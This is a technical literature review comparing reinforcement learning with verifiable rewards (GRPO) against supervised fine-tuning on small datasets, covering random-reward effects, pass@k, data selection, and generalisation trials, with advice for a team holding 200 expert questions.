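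*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, reports that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and that Qwen's gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME competition. The review describes two other explanations for gains from random rewards. One is that Qwen's training data was contaminated with test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, and on an uncontaminated benchmark only correct rewards gave stable gains. The other is the strength of the starting model, since the clipping bias may be too small to matter and some models outside the Qwen family also gain.

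*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) supports part of the second view. It finds that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change the model's entropy, or how widely it spreads probability over possible tokens. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the prompt also told the model to solve a mathematics problem, and the same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Contamination with particular test problems can't easily explain this pattern.

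A higher score on an old benchmark is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the answer keys. The team could measure how much of the gain depended on the keys by repeating the training on the same 200 questions with random rewards.

### Existing ability or new reasoning

If a random reward can improve a model so much, perhaps RLVR only makes a model more reliable at what it can already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, using pass@k at increasing values of $k$. Most of their mathematics comparisons were between models before RLVR and the same models after RLVR on the thousands of problems in the GSM8K and MATH training sets.

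The trained models were ahead at $k = 1$, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the untrained models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science problems, an untrained 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at $k = 128$. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes correct solutions more frequent but narrows the range of problems a model can solve. Distillation, which is SFT on the output of a stronger model, widened that range.

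With enough attempts, however, a model can get the right answer by luck. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore use a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT) are correct. They had an 8-billion-parameter model judge each chain of thought several times. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR on about 17,000 problems. The base model again caught up on ordinary pass@k, but on CoT-Pass@K the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every $K$ up to 1,024. Its lead was small on MATH500 and another competition set, and it had none on Minerva.

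Yue and colleagues had already read some of the untrained models' reasoning to check whether correct answers were just luck. For 25 GSM8K questions that the untrained model got right in fewer than 5% of attempts, they found at least one sound solution to 24. For similarly hard AIME 2024 questions, they found one for five out of six. Luck therefore can't explain all of the untrained models' success. Wen and colleagues' argument relies mainly on two competitions with 30 problems each and on a judge that makes mistakes. They have good evidence that RLVR makes sound reasoning more common, but it's less clear that the trained model can solve problems it couldn't solve before.

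Ordinary pass@k would be nearly useless for multiple-choice items, because a model that guesses at random among four options has a 99% chance of choosing the correct answer at least once in 16 attempts.

Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO favours sound reasoning on average, provided that it leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. If a share $c$ of attempts reason soundly, and sound and flawed attempts succeed with probabilities $\alpha$ and $\beta$, then in a large group the expected advantage of a sound attempt is

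$$\frac{(1-c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Multiple choice raises $\beta$. Suppose 30% of attempts reason soundly and always succeed. If flawed attempts never succeed, a sound attempt has an expected advantage of 1.53. If they guess the right letter a quarter of the time, this falls to 1.05, while the expected advantage of a flawed attempt rises from −0.65 to −0.45. Training still pushes in the right direction, but less strongly.

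When Wen and colleagues repeated the training, the share of correct answers based on sound reasoning rose steadily. In Mroueh's idealised analysis this share stays constant, but it treats each question separately, and sound reasoning probably carries over between questions better than luck does. The improvement was slow, and after 180 steps a substantial fraction of the model's responses still contained flawed reasoning, even though it got most of the easier training questions right almost every time.

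### One hundred to five hundred examples

Newly generated problems avoid the risk that a model has already seen the test problems. Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Less*, wrote programs that generate three kinds of problems: counting the numbers that meet certain conditions, finding structures in graphs, and tracking objects that move on a grid. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and LoRA on 100, 200 or 500 problems of one kind.

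Ten language models first tried each problem once. Problems that at least 67% of them solved counted as easy, and the mixed sets drew about equally on easy, medium and hard problems. All the test sets were mixed. This table gives the test accuracy (%) by number of training problems:

| Training set | Untrained | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, easy | 31.3 | 21.9 | 40.0 | 44.2 |
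| Counting, mixed | 31.3 | 44.2 | 43.4 | 35.5 |
| Graph, easy | 29.4 | 33.3 | 32.9 | 36.5 |
| Graph, mixed | 29.4 | 29.1 | 32.7 | 34.0 |
| Spatial, easy | 26.1 | 49.9 | 56.7 | 53.1 |
| Spatial, mixed | 26.1 | 56.6 | 54.3 | 55.7 |

Bauer and colleagues claim that training on mixed difficulty gives up to 5 times the sample efficiency. The figure comes from the counting problems, where 100 mixed examples and 500 easy ones both gave 44.2% accuracy. This is thin evidence. The counting test had 200 questions, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and nobody repeated the runs with different random seeds. The accuracies in the paper's text for the mixed counting runs (50.0%, 50.5% and 40.0%) also differ from those in its table. On the spatial problems, 100 mixed examples beat 500 easy ones, but 200 easy ones did as well as the 100 mixed. On the graph problems, easy sets did better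 than mixed ones at every size.

The sets also differed in ways other than difficulty. The mixed graph problems had larger graphs, with 14.9 nodes on average against 12.6, and the model more often ran out of its 2,048 tokens before giving an answer. In 67% to 73% of responses during mixed graph training, the program could not extract an answer. The mixed spatial set contained more questions about relative orientation, and the model did much better on those questions after mixed training. Bauer and colleagues warn against attributing the differences to any single property.

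More data did not reliably help, probably because the number of training steps was fixed. The model attempted each problem in a set of 100 about five times as often as each problem in a set of 500, and models trained on the larger mixed counting sets were still improving on validation questions when training stopped.

The worst result came from training on 100 easy counting problems, which left the model more than nine points below its untrained score. Its validation reward reached 0.89 at step 150 but fell to 0.59 at step 300, so a small team that held out some questions and saved checkpoints could have stopped in time.

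Neither Wang and colleagues nor Bauer and colleagues trained a model with SFT on the same problems, so they show that RLVR can work with 1 or 100 problems, but not that it works better than SFT. SFT on a few complete, well-formatted solutions might also have stopped Qwen2.5-Math from repeating itself, and SFT on 100 worked solutions might have doubled accuracy on the spatial problems with far less computation. Their experiments also can't separate the benefit of the problems from the benefit of the training method. That requires trials that give both methods the same data, or at least a comparison such as GRPO against RFT on a counting task.

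### Getting more from few labels

As a model improves, more of its training questions become too easy for it to learn from. In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 12,000 mathematics problems. Within 50 steps, the model was solving more than half of the problems on all eight attempts, and this share settled at about 75%. They address this by joining easy problems into harder ones. For example, if the first problem's answer is 7 and the second problem contains the number 1, the new problem defines X as the first answer, replaces the 1 with Y, and states that Y is 6 less than X, so the model has to solve the first problem to get the second right.

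Training on 12,000 composed problems instead of the 12,000 originals raised the average score over six benchmarks from 28.1% to 30.3% for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 31.2% to 33.6% at 8 billion and from 37.5% to 40.9% at 14 billion. The 30-billion-parameter model gained 11.5 points, but with ordinary RLVR it had scored below the 14-billion one, so a weak baseline probably inflates that figure. Simply placing two problems side by side gave worse results than training on the originals alone.

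Composition also makes lucky answers rarer. Only 0.43% of the attempts that Xu and colleagues analysed reached the right final answer with a wrong intermediate value.

None of this was done with a small dataset. In the closest test, Xu and colleagues built the composed problems from only 1,000 originals, and the model averaged 28.0%, almost the same as with all 12,000. They see this as promising for limited data. But they didn't train on those 1,000 originals alone, and Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a small subset might have matched the full set even without composition.

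With 200 questions, the team could form 39,800 ordered pairs, but every pair would still have one of the same 200 final answers. The method also needs a numerical answer in the first question and a replaceable number in the second, which many questions with explanatory answers don't have.

The model can also supply some of the labels itself. *DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines several methods for doing this in one software framework. The most successful, GeoMin, takes the majority answer among the model's attempts at an unlabelled question as the provisional correct answer. It keeps that answer only if the model's internal activations resemble those on labelled questions that the model got right or wrong. With labels for 10% of the training problems, GeoMin scored 47.9% on mathematics and 69.5% on general reasoning, against 46.7% and 69.0% with all the labels. The problems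 came from a collection of about 103,000, so even 10% is probably thousands of labels.

Selection can also shrink the training set. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues labelled 29.3% of about 14,000 problems, discarded those that the model seemed to have mastered, and trained on the remaining 57.9%. The model scored 0.3 points higher on mathematics than one trained on all the problems with full labels. On an instruction-following task, training on about 310 selected examples roughly matched training on the full 2,380 on one benchmark and beat it by 6.3% on another. It took about 110 training steps, compared with 300 for the full set.

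Yang and colleagues' test on loan applications is closest to the team's situation. The model had to predict a customer's credit-limit range from 500 labelled examples and 1,000 unlabelled ones. They don't disclose the actual accuracies, only scores relative to the result from the labelled examples alone, which they set at 100. Adding the unlabelled examples with GeoMin's filter gave a score of 114, while adding them all and accepting the majority answer for each gave 97.

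## Trials that gave both methods the same small dataset

Two trials from late 2026 each compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on the same small dataset, and they got opposite results. In one, GRPO beat fine-tuning by 8 to 11 percentage points after training on 73 to 100 problems. In the other, fine-tuning on 1,200 examples nearly solved the benchmark, and GRPO added almost nothing. However, the first trial fine-tuned the model on its own correct attempts, while the second used perfect answers that the model could rarely have written itself.

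### GRPO against fine-tuning on the model's own successes

*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compares GRPO with RFT on the kind of counting problems that Bauer and colleagues generated. A typical problem is to take the integers from 3 to 51, keep those divisible by 8, square them, reverse the digits of each square and find the median. The answer is always a single integer that a program can check exactly.

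Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base with LoRA. Before training, he had the model attempt each problem eight times, and counted a problem as easy if at least six attempts succeeded and as hard if at most one did. He used three training sets: 100 easy problems, 100 problems of mixed difficulty, and the 73 of those mixed problems that the model solved in one to seven of its eight attempts. At the start of training, these 73 are the problems most likely to give GRPO a group containing both correct and incorrect answers.

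For RFT, the untrained model made 192 attempts at each problem, and the correct ones became the fine-tuning data. GRPO ran for 300 steps, each with eight attempts at eight problems. Both methods therefore had 19,200 attempts to learn from on each set of 100. Chaudhry tried nine combinations of learning rate and training length for RFT on each set and kept the best, while GRPO used a single untuned recipe. This table gives the accuracy (%) on 300 new problems, averaged over three runs:

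| Training set | Untrained | RFT | GRPO | GRPO's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 67.3 | 65.9 | 74.3 | 8.4 |
| 100 mixed | 67.3 | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 |
| 73 sometimes solved | 67.3 | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 |

Chaudhry registered the comparison on the 73 problems before training and added the comparisons on the other two sets after seeing the test results. On the 73 problems, GRPO had more attempts than RFT (19,200 against 14,016). The extra attempts probably don't explain GRPO's lead, which was about as large on the other two sets, where both methods had the same number of attempts.

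Most of GRPO's gain came from hard problems. The untrained model solved 29% of the hard test problems, the RFT models 23% to 30%, and the GRPO model trained on the mixed set 58%. RFT had few hard examples to learn from. Of the 7,961 correct attempts it kept from the mixed set, only 595 were at the 34 hard problems, and five problems had no correct attempt. GRPO samples eight attempts each time it draws a problem and gives a rare success extra weight. Chaudhry suggests that RFT might have done better if it had capped the number of successes it kept per problem.

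Training with GRPO on only the easy problems also raised accuracy on the hard test problems, from 29% to 41%. Training on some questions can therefore improve accuracy on others, which the theory doesn't account for.

The theory correctly predicted that RFT would improve if it sampled again from the improved model. With three rounds of sampling and fine-tuning on the 73 problems, RFT reached 70.1%, recovering 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap, or about 30%. That share is rough because evaluating the same model on a different machine could change its accuracy by up to 2.3 points. Several differences could explain the rest of the gap. GRPO also learned from failures, refreshed its attempts 300 times instead of three, and used a higher learning rate. Chaudhry notes that Xiong and colleagues (2025) found filtered fine-tuning competitive with GRPO when it resampled at every iteration, using about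 860,000 problems.

Chaudhry also wrongly predicted that RFT would recover most of GRPO's advantage if it trained only on the 73 problems that the model sometimes solved. It scored 2.7 points lower than RFT trained on all 100 mixed problems. The selection made little difference to GRPO, which already ignores groups with uniform outcomes. On the mixed set, the share of such groups rose from 26–29% early in training to 61–70% at the end, so the training signal was running out, as expected from the theory for a small dataset.

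Training on the mixed set took 27 GPU-hours with GRPO and 7 with the chosen RFT run, although the search for good RFT settings took another 22.

### What the control rewards and 64 attempts showed

Chaudhry also ran GRPO on the mixed set with two rewards that ignored correctness. A random reward lowered test accuracy from 67.3% to 47.7%, and a reward for any explicitly stated final answer lowered it to 63.7%. Rewarding correct answers with the same recipe raised it to 78.7%. The answer keys therefore mattered, unlike in the experiments where random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math by 21 points. Each control was a single run, but the gaps are large.

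Formatting still explains some of the other gains. The accuracies above come from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token. With more random sampling, the untrained model scored 42.5%, single-round RFT 51% to 54%, and GRPO 70% to 77%. Training with the format reward alone gave 60.3%, so better formatting could account for all of RFT's improvement on this measure. On 500 GSM8K problems, training with the format reward gave 93.2%, about the same as GRPO with correct answers (92.7% to 93.3%).

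GRPO made the model more reliable but did not increase the number of problems it could solve. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 test problems, the untrained model solved 98%, and the GRPO models solved 95.7% to 96.7%. This agrees with what Yue and colleagues found on larger datasets. However, the untrained model left only two problems unsolved, so the test could barely have detected a new ability.

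Chaudhry drew no conclusion about harder problems because the GRPO models often reached the limit of 4,352 tokens per response, and the program marked any response that reached it as wrong. On the main test, at most about 10% of a GRPO model's responses reached the limit. Even if every cut-off RFT response were counted as right and every cut-off GRPO response as wrong, GRPO would still lead by 6.0 to 7.8 points.

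On 200 out-of-distribution problems, with wider ranges and more steps, GRPO scored 31% to 34% and RFT 26% to 29%. But the limit cut off 20% to 55% of the GRPO models' responses, enough to change the result in either direction. Chaudhry later doubled the limit for the models trained on the 73 problems, and GRPO's lead on the harder problems grew to 11.5 points, though 11% to 31% of the GRPO models' responses were still cut off.

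This trial is most relevant to the team with 200 questions if the experts supply only final answers. In that case, RFT is the obvious way to use SFT, and GRPO would probably do better on questions that the model sometimes gets right. The trial doesn't compare GRPO with SFT on experts' worked solutions.

### GRPO against gold demonstrations

Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, did run SFT on answers from outside the model. Each task shows a broken configuration for training an AI model, with log extracts, and the model being tested has to name the fault, calculate certain quantities and correct the settings. A program checks each part separately and gives partial credit. The generator that wrote the tasks also supplied the gold answers, which are correct by construction.

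They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 1,200 tasks. In a pilot, one pass of SFT raised the average score on hard tasks from 0.311 to 0.785, while 15 steps of GRPO gave 0.314. They then changed their main question to what GRPO adds after SFT, and fixed the analysis in writing before a longer run. The full run used two passes of SFT and 60 steps of GRPO:

| Test set | Untrained | GRPO only | SFT only | SFT, then GRPO |
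|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (200 tasks) | 0.309 | 0.325 | 0.828 | 0.830 |
| Out of distribution (241 tasks) | 0.340 | 0.370 | 0.855 | 0.858 |

The planned analysis covered tasks with calculations or interacting faults. On a scale of 0 to 100, GRPO after SFT added 0.22 points on the hard set (95% interval −0.06 to 0.51) and 0.33 points on the out-of-distribution set (95% interval 0.02 to 0.68). The second interval barely excludes zero, and a gain of a third of a point would hardly matter to the team even if it were certain. The intervals reflect variation between tasks but not between training runs, because Sagtani and Garg trained each model only once.

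The conditions were ideal for SFT because one generator wrote all the tasks and answers, and even the out-of-distribution set changed only the wording and some parameters. On tasks where the most conspicuous log message was misleading, one pass of SFT raised the score from 0.100 to 1.000. A jump that large suggests the model learned regularities of the generator, perhaps along with some skill at diagnosis. Answers from several human experts would vary more and contain some mistakes. Sagtani and Garg acknowledge that their perfect demonstrations favour SFT.

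### Why the two trials disagree

The studies differ most in what new information SFT gave the model. Chaudhry's RFT models trained on text that the untrained model had written, so the only new information was which attempts the program kept. Sagtani and Garg's gold answers contained fault names, values and corrections that the model would often have got wrong. Theory predicts a large advantage for SFT in that situation.

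The untrained models also differed in ability. Chaudhry's model could solve nearly every problem within 64 attempts, so GRPO mostly had to make existing abilities more reliable. Sagtani and Garg's model began with an average score of 0.309, but the scoring gave partial credit, so the model could have often got one part of a task right and almost never the whole task.

Sagtani and Garg hypothesize that GRPO had little signal to learn from after SFT because the model kept making the same mistakes. On 95 of the 160 hard tasks that the model hadn't fully mastered, its three test attempts all received the same score. If all eight attempts in a GRPO group receive the same score, whether 0 or 0.75, every advantage is zero and GRPO gets no signal from those scores. However, equal scores can come from different mistakes, and three equal scores don't guarantee that eight would be equal.

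Sagtani and Garg's GRPO runs were also very short. Each had 60 steps, with 16 tasks per step and eight attempts per task. That makes 7,680 attempts, or an average of 6.4 for each of the 1,200 tasks. Chaudhry's models made 192 attempts at each of 100 problems, with a learning rate 50 times as high, although LoRA usually needs higher rates. Sagtani and Garg limit their conclusion to this scale, and a longer run could well produce a larger effect. The effect would have to be much larger to change the ranking, because GRPO without SFT was about 50 points behind.

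After SFT, the team could choose its next step by sampling each question eight times and reading the wrong answers. If the model sometimes gets a question right, GRPO has something to reinforce. If it makes the same mistake every time, another demonstration or a correction from an expert is probably a better use of money.

### Small trials with images

Several small comparisons of SFT and GRPO use models that process images as well as text. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Visual-RFT*, trained Qwen2-VL-2B to identify types of flowers, pets, aircraft and cars, and to find objects in photographs. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MedVLM-R1*, trained the same model on 600 multiple-choice questions about MRI scans, with two to six options each. The scores are accuracies (%) except in the detection and location tests, which measure how well the model's boxes match the correct ones on a scale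 of 0 to 100:

| Trial | Training set | Test | Untrained | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 1 image per type | Classification | 56.0 | 51.7 | 80.3 |
| | 16 images per type | Classification | 56.0 | 64.0 | 85.3 |
| | 8 images | Object detection | 19.6 | 19.5 | 33.6 |
| | 128 images | Object detection | 19.6 | 31.3 | 46.8 |
| | 239 images | Locating a described object | 26.9 | 28.3 | 37.6 |
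| Pan and colleagues | 600 MRI questions | MRI | 61.7 | 94.0 | 95.3 |
| | 600 MRI questions | CT | 50.7 | 54.3 | 70.3 |
| | 600 MRI questions | X-ray | 53.0 | 34.0 | 69.0 |

*Visual-RFT* highlights a gain of 24.3 points over the untrained model from one image per type, while GRPO's lead over SFT was 28.6 points. The paper puts the training set at around 100 samples, and the extended version, *Visual-RFT++* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), puts it at a few hundred. Both may be right, because the four collections have 102, 37, 100 and 196 types, so one image of each type makes about 109 per collection on average and 435 in total.

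The SFT baseline looks weak. On cars, SFT with one image per type lowered accuracy from 56.8% to 30.0%. With 16 images per type, more than 3,000 correctly labelled images in total, it reached only 41.5%. Scores so far below the model's accuracy before fine-tuning suggest poor settings or a problem with the answer format. SFT did much better on aircraft, where one image per type raised accuracy from 45.9% to 65.3%, compared with 72.5% for GRPO.

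The object detection reward also gave partial credit, based on how closely the model's boxes overlapped the correct ones and how confident the model was in each box. Two imperfect attempts would rarely get the same score, so GRPO could learn from groups with no completely correct attempt, which it can't do when the verifier only compares letters.

GRPO's lead was smaller with a 7-billion-parameter model. That model scored 40.4 before training, 43.9 after GRPO on the 239 images, and 39.1 after SFT on the same images. *Visual-RFT++* also reports another small trial, in which the models trained on ten images for each of 48 kinds of object and were tested on 17 other kinds. The 2-billion-parameter model rose from 9.6 to 27.9 with GRPO and to 16.7 with SFT. The larger model rose from 25.0 to 32.3 with GRPO and to 26.9 with SFT.

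The MRI trial is the closest of these to the team's plan, because it used a few hundred multiple-choice questions. On new MRI questions, GRPO led SFT by only 1.3 points, or four questions out of 300. GRPO was far ahead on CT scans and X-rays, which neither model had trained on. SFT left the model 19 points worse on X-rays than before training.

However, the trial varied the form of the response as well as the training method. The SFT model learned to give only a letter, while the GRPO model learned to write out its reasoning first. SFT on written medical reasoning might have generalised better, but Pan and colleagues argue that such data is too expensive to produce in quantity.

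They also report that the GRPO model's accuracy fell substantially on questions without options. In one of their examples, the model answered a question about a spine scan by ruling out a stomach ulcer and liver cirrhosis, and picked one of the two remaining options without much analysis. In others, it gave the right letter with no meaningful reasoning. A high multiple-choice score could therefore be misleading if the team ultimately wants explanations in sentences.

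### A larger dataset on an unfamiliar subject

*Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) tests models on assigning billing codes to hospital stays, a task that requires a lot of unfamiliar knowledge. American hospitals give each stay one of more than 700 codes, based on the main diagnosis and its complications. Models have probably seen little of this material because medical records are private. The full training set had 236,192 cases, more than a thousand times the team's 200 questions.

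GRPO alone failed. Untuned Qwen2.5 models quickly learned the required answer format but did not learn to produce correct codes. The researchers then had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model write an explanation for each correct code, and used these explanations for SFT. After SFT, GRPO worked, and its final accuracy rose by about the same number of points with each doubling of the SFT data. The best model was trained on 90% of the cases with SFT and 10% with GRPO, and reached 54.8% accuracy.

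In experiments on a subset of 46,758 cases, GRPO added about 10 points to the SFT model's accuracy, regardless of how the researchers divided the data. This is far more than the 0.2 points in Sagtani and Garg's trial, perhaps because the model's errors were more variable. GRPO raised pass@1 and majority-vote accuracy but lowered pass@8, which suggests that it mostly concentrated the model's attempts on codes it already produced some of the time. This fits Sagtani and Garg's hypothesis, although the GRPO runs were also much larger.

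Producing more mixed-outcome groups did not help much. Resampling any group with equal rewards until the rewards differed and at least one was positive gave 39.2% accuracy, compared with 38.5% for ordinary GRPO. Without the requirement for a positive reward, accuracy was 20.3%. The signal GRPO gets from a group of wrong answers with slightly different partial credit is apparently not always useful.

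The model also did better when it gave the code before explaining it. Rewarding it for reasoning first lowered accuracy from 38.5% to 35.5%. Long reasoning may add little on questions that mainly require recall, which weakens one of the arguments for RLVR on the team's more factual questions.

### Combining demonstrations with reinforcement learning

The team can combine the two methods. In *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance*, Yan, Schwing and Wang (2026) propose FEST, which adds a small number of demonstrations to GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on about 46,000 mathematics problems with answers only, plus 128 random problems with full solutions.

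On those 128 problems, FEST compares each demonstration with an attempt that the model has just made. It raises the probability of the demonstration and lowers that of the attempt, with a weight of

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(r^- - r^+)\big)$$

Here $r^+$ is the increase in the demonstration's log-probability since the start of training, $r^-$ is the same quantity for the attempt, $\beta$ is a small constant and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to one between 0 and 1. At the start, $r^+$ and $r^-$ are both 0, so the weight is 0.5. If $\beta$ is 0.01 and the demonstration's log-probability later rises by 200 more than the attempt's, the weight falls to 0.12. FEST therefore makes smaller updates from a demonstration once the model has learned it. Otherwise the model could overfit badly, because it trains on all 128 demonstrations in each of the 600 steps.

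The best version of FEST averaged 42.4% over six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.8% for GRPO on the answer-only problems. Running GRPO on the 128 extra problems as well gave 40.6%, and adding SFT on the demonstrations with a declining weight gave 39.9%, so the demonstrations helped little until Yan and colleagues combined them with the model's own attempts. With two other random sets of 128 demonstrations, FEST beat plain GRPO by about 1.5 points.

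Training repeatedly on 128 problems also lowered GRPO's pass@8 to 54.8%, from 59.7% without them. FEST reached 61.1%. The team should watch for a similar drop if it makes hundreds of passes over 200 questions. It can't assume that FEST would give it the same gain, because the method still relied on 46,000 other problems with known answers.

Another way to combine the methods is to divide the problems between them. In *Learning What to Learn*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two small models attempt each of the 7,473 GSM8K training problems 64 times. SFT began with problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, then moved to harder ones, for which a stronger model had written and simplified solutions. The model then trained with GRPO only on problems it had solved at least once. For the others, the stronger model found the first mistake in a failed attempt and wrote a correction,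 which was used in another round of SFT.

After two rounds, the average over five benchmarks rose from 39.4% to 49.7% for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 44.1% for GRPO alone. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the average rose from 16.2% to 48.5%, compared with 39.2% for GRPO alone. Much of the advantage over GRPO alone could come from the stronger model's solutions, which GRPO alone was not given.

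In a narrower test, He and colleagues isolated the effect of problem choice on GRPO. Leaving out the problems that the Qwen model never solved raised its average from 42.2% to 44.2%, and using them for SFT raised it to 45.3%. Chaudhry found no such benefit from selecting problems for GRPO, but there was less to gain because only five of the 100 mixed counting problems were never solved in 192 attempts.

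This approach is practical with 200 questions, because sampling each one 64 times takes 12,800 attempts and no expert time. The team could then pay experts to explain only the questions the model never got right, and use GRPO on those it sometimes got right.

SFT before GRPO can also hurt performance. In *SFT or RL?* (2025), vision-language models that had SFT on 5,000 examples before GRPO did 13.5% worse on average than models trained with GRPO alone. The SFT models started with higher rewards but improved little, and the GRPO-only models soon overtook them. In *BLEUBERI* (2025), which trains models to follow open-ended instructions, SFT before GRPO helped Llama-3.1-8B but hurt Qwen models. A team with the resources should therefore run GRPO from both the original model and the SFT model.

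### Training method and answer format together

No published trial appears to have compared SFT with RLVR by training on the same few hundred questions in both open-ended and multiple-choice form. That comparison would answer the team's question most directly.

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions with SFT and with GRPO, then tested both models on full questions and on the options alone. Given only the options, both models still beat random guessing, and GRPO had no large advantage over SFT. The study comes fairly close to comparing training formats, but it varied the format only at test time and trained neither model on an open-ended version of the same questions.

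Pan and colleagues compared the two methods on multiple-choice questions only, and *BLEUBERI* compared them on 5,000 open-ended instructions. The trials also used different models, subjects and rewards, so comparing their results wouldn't isolate the effect of format. *BLEUBERI* also notes that no comparison of SFT and GRPO is strictly fair, because the two methods optimise the model in fundamentally different ways.

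The team could run a small version of the missing trial itself. It would keep 50 of its 200 questions for testing and train four models on the other 150, one for each combination of method (SFT or GRPO) and question format (open-ended or multiple-choice). It would test every model on the 50 questions in both formats. With so few test questions, an accuracy near 50% would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so only a large difference would be clear. The open-ended GRPO run would need a verifier that can recognise a correct explanation in different words.

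## Tests of memorisation and generalisation

The best-known claim about the two methods, that SFT memorises and reinforcement learning generalises, comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested both methods on two tasks whose rules or images changed between training and testing. The claim would give the team a good reason to avoid SFT if it held for 200 questions. But in two later papers, SFT generalised about as well as reinforcement learning when its training data was changed.

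### Changed rules in a card game and a navigation task

Chu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that accepts text and images. In the card game, the model had to write an equation that combined the values of four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model followed written directions through city streets. It had to give its turns as compass directions in training and as left or right in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule.

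Two further tests kept the rules and changed the images, from black suits to red ones and from New York to 18 routes in nine cities. Both methods started from the same model, which had already had some SFT, and used the same amount of computation. The scores are success rates (%), except that the changed-rule navigation scores are the share of individual steps that were correct:

| Task | Change in the test | Starting model | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
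|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | Face-card values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, images | Face-card values | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | Left and right | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | Left and right | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Cards, images | Red suits | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation, images | New cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

The gaps between SFT and reinforcement learning vary in importance. In text navigation, SFT ruined the performance of a model that had been getting four out of five steps right. In the card game with new values, reinforcement learning still failed on about 85% of hands. In the new cities, SFT lost only one route out of 18, while reinforcement learning gained 11.

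Chu and colleagues define memorisation as the ability to reproduce near-exact copies of training examples, but the changed-rule tests instead measure whether a model follows a new instruction. A model that identifies the correct direction but writes "north" when the prompt requires "left" scores no higher than one that has only memorised routes.

The model also practised different things under the two methods. The SFT demonstrations were expert answers in a fixed format, without free reasoning. In reinforcement learning, the model could try each hand up to five times and saw the verifier's message after each failure. Reinforcement learning improved the score under the new card values by 0.5 points with one try per hand and by 6.0 points with ten. However, SFT on examples that included mistakes and verifier messages still did worse under the new card values.

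Reinforcement learning also depended on SFT. Every run on the card game without SFT failed, because the verifier could not score the model's long, unstructured answers. But too much SFT was harmful. When reinforcement learning started from a badly overfitted model, it could not restore performance under the new rule.

### Varied prompts and written reasoning

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested whether SFT models had lost the skill or were no longer using the instructions. Their training sets were 10,000 hands of the card game and 3,981 single moves from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets.

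In one test, the prompt renamed the four moves but the program still accepted only the old names, so a model that followed the prompt would fail. After SFT on bare answers, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 93% of these puzzles, almost as many as with the original prompt (98%). When the program accepted only the new names, the model solved none. It could still play, but it ignored the move names in the prompt, which had never changed in training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did the same in the card game. This doesn't explain the Qwen model's results in the card game, where it scored only 1% even when the program kept the old card values.

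Lin and colleagues then changed the training data in two ways. They varied the prompts, by naming the Sokoban moves with random words and giving the face cards different values, and they added written reasoning to the demonstrations. This table gives the Qwen model's success rates (%):

| Training | Sokoban, as trained | Renamed moves | Larger grid, two boxes | Cards, as trained | Face cards worth 5 | Numbers from 14 to 19 |
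|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98 | 0 | 19 | 61 | 23 | 2 |
| SFT, answers, varied prompts | 91 | 88 | 9 | 78 | 71 | 3 |
| SFT, reasoning | 100 | 58 | 28 | 95 | 90 | 80 |
| SFT, reasoning, varied prompts | 100 | 98 | 40 | 96 | 93 | 84 |
| GRPO after brief SFT | 90 | 67 | 10 | 93 | 80 | 69 |

Varied prompts fixed most of the failures on changed instructions but did not help with harder problems. Written reasoning helped with both, especially in the card game. Keeping the model close to its starting point helped less. With the strongest penalty on weight changes, Llama solved 48% to 67% of the puzzles with renamed moves, up from none, but its success rate with the original prompt fell from 92% to 77%.

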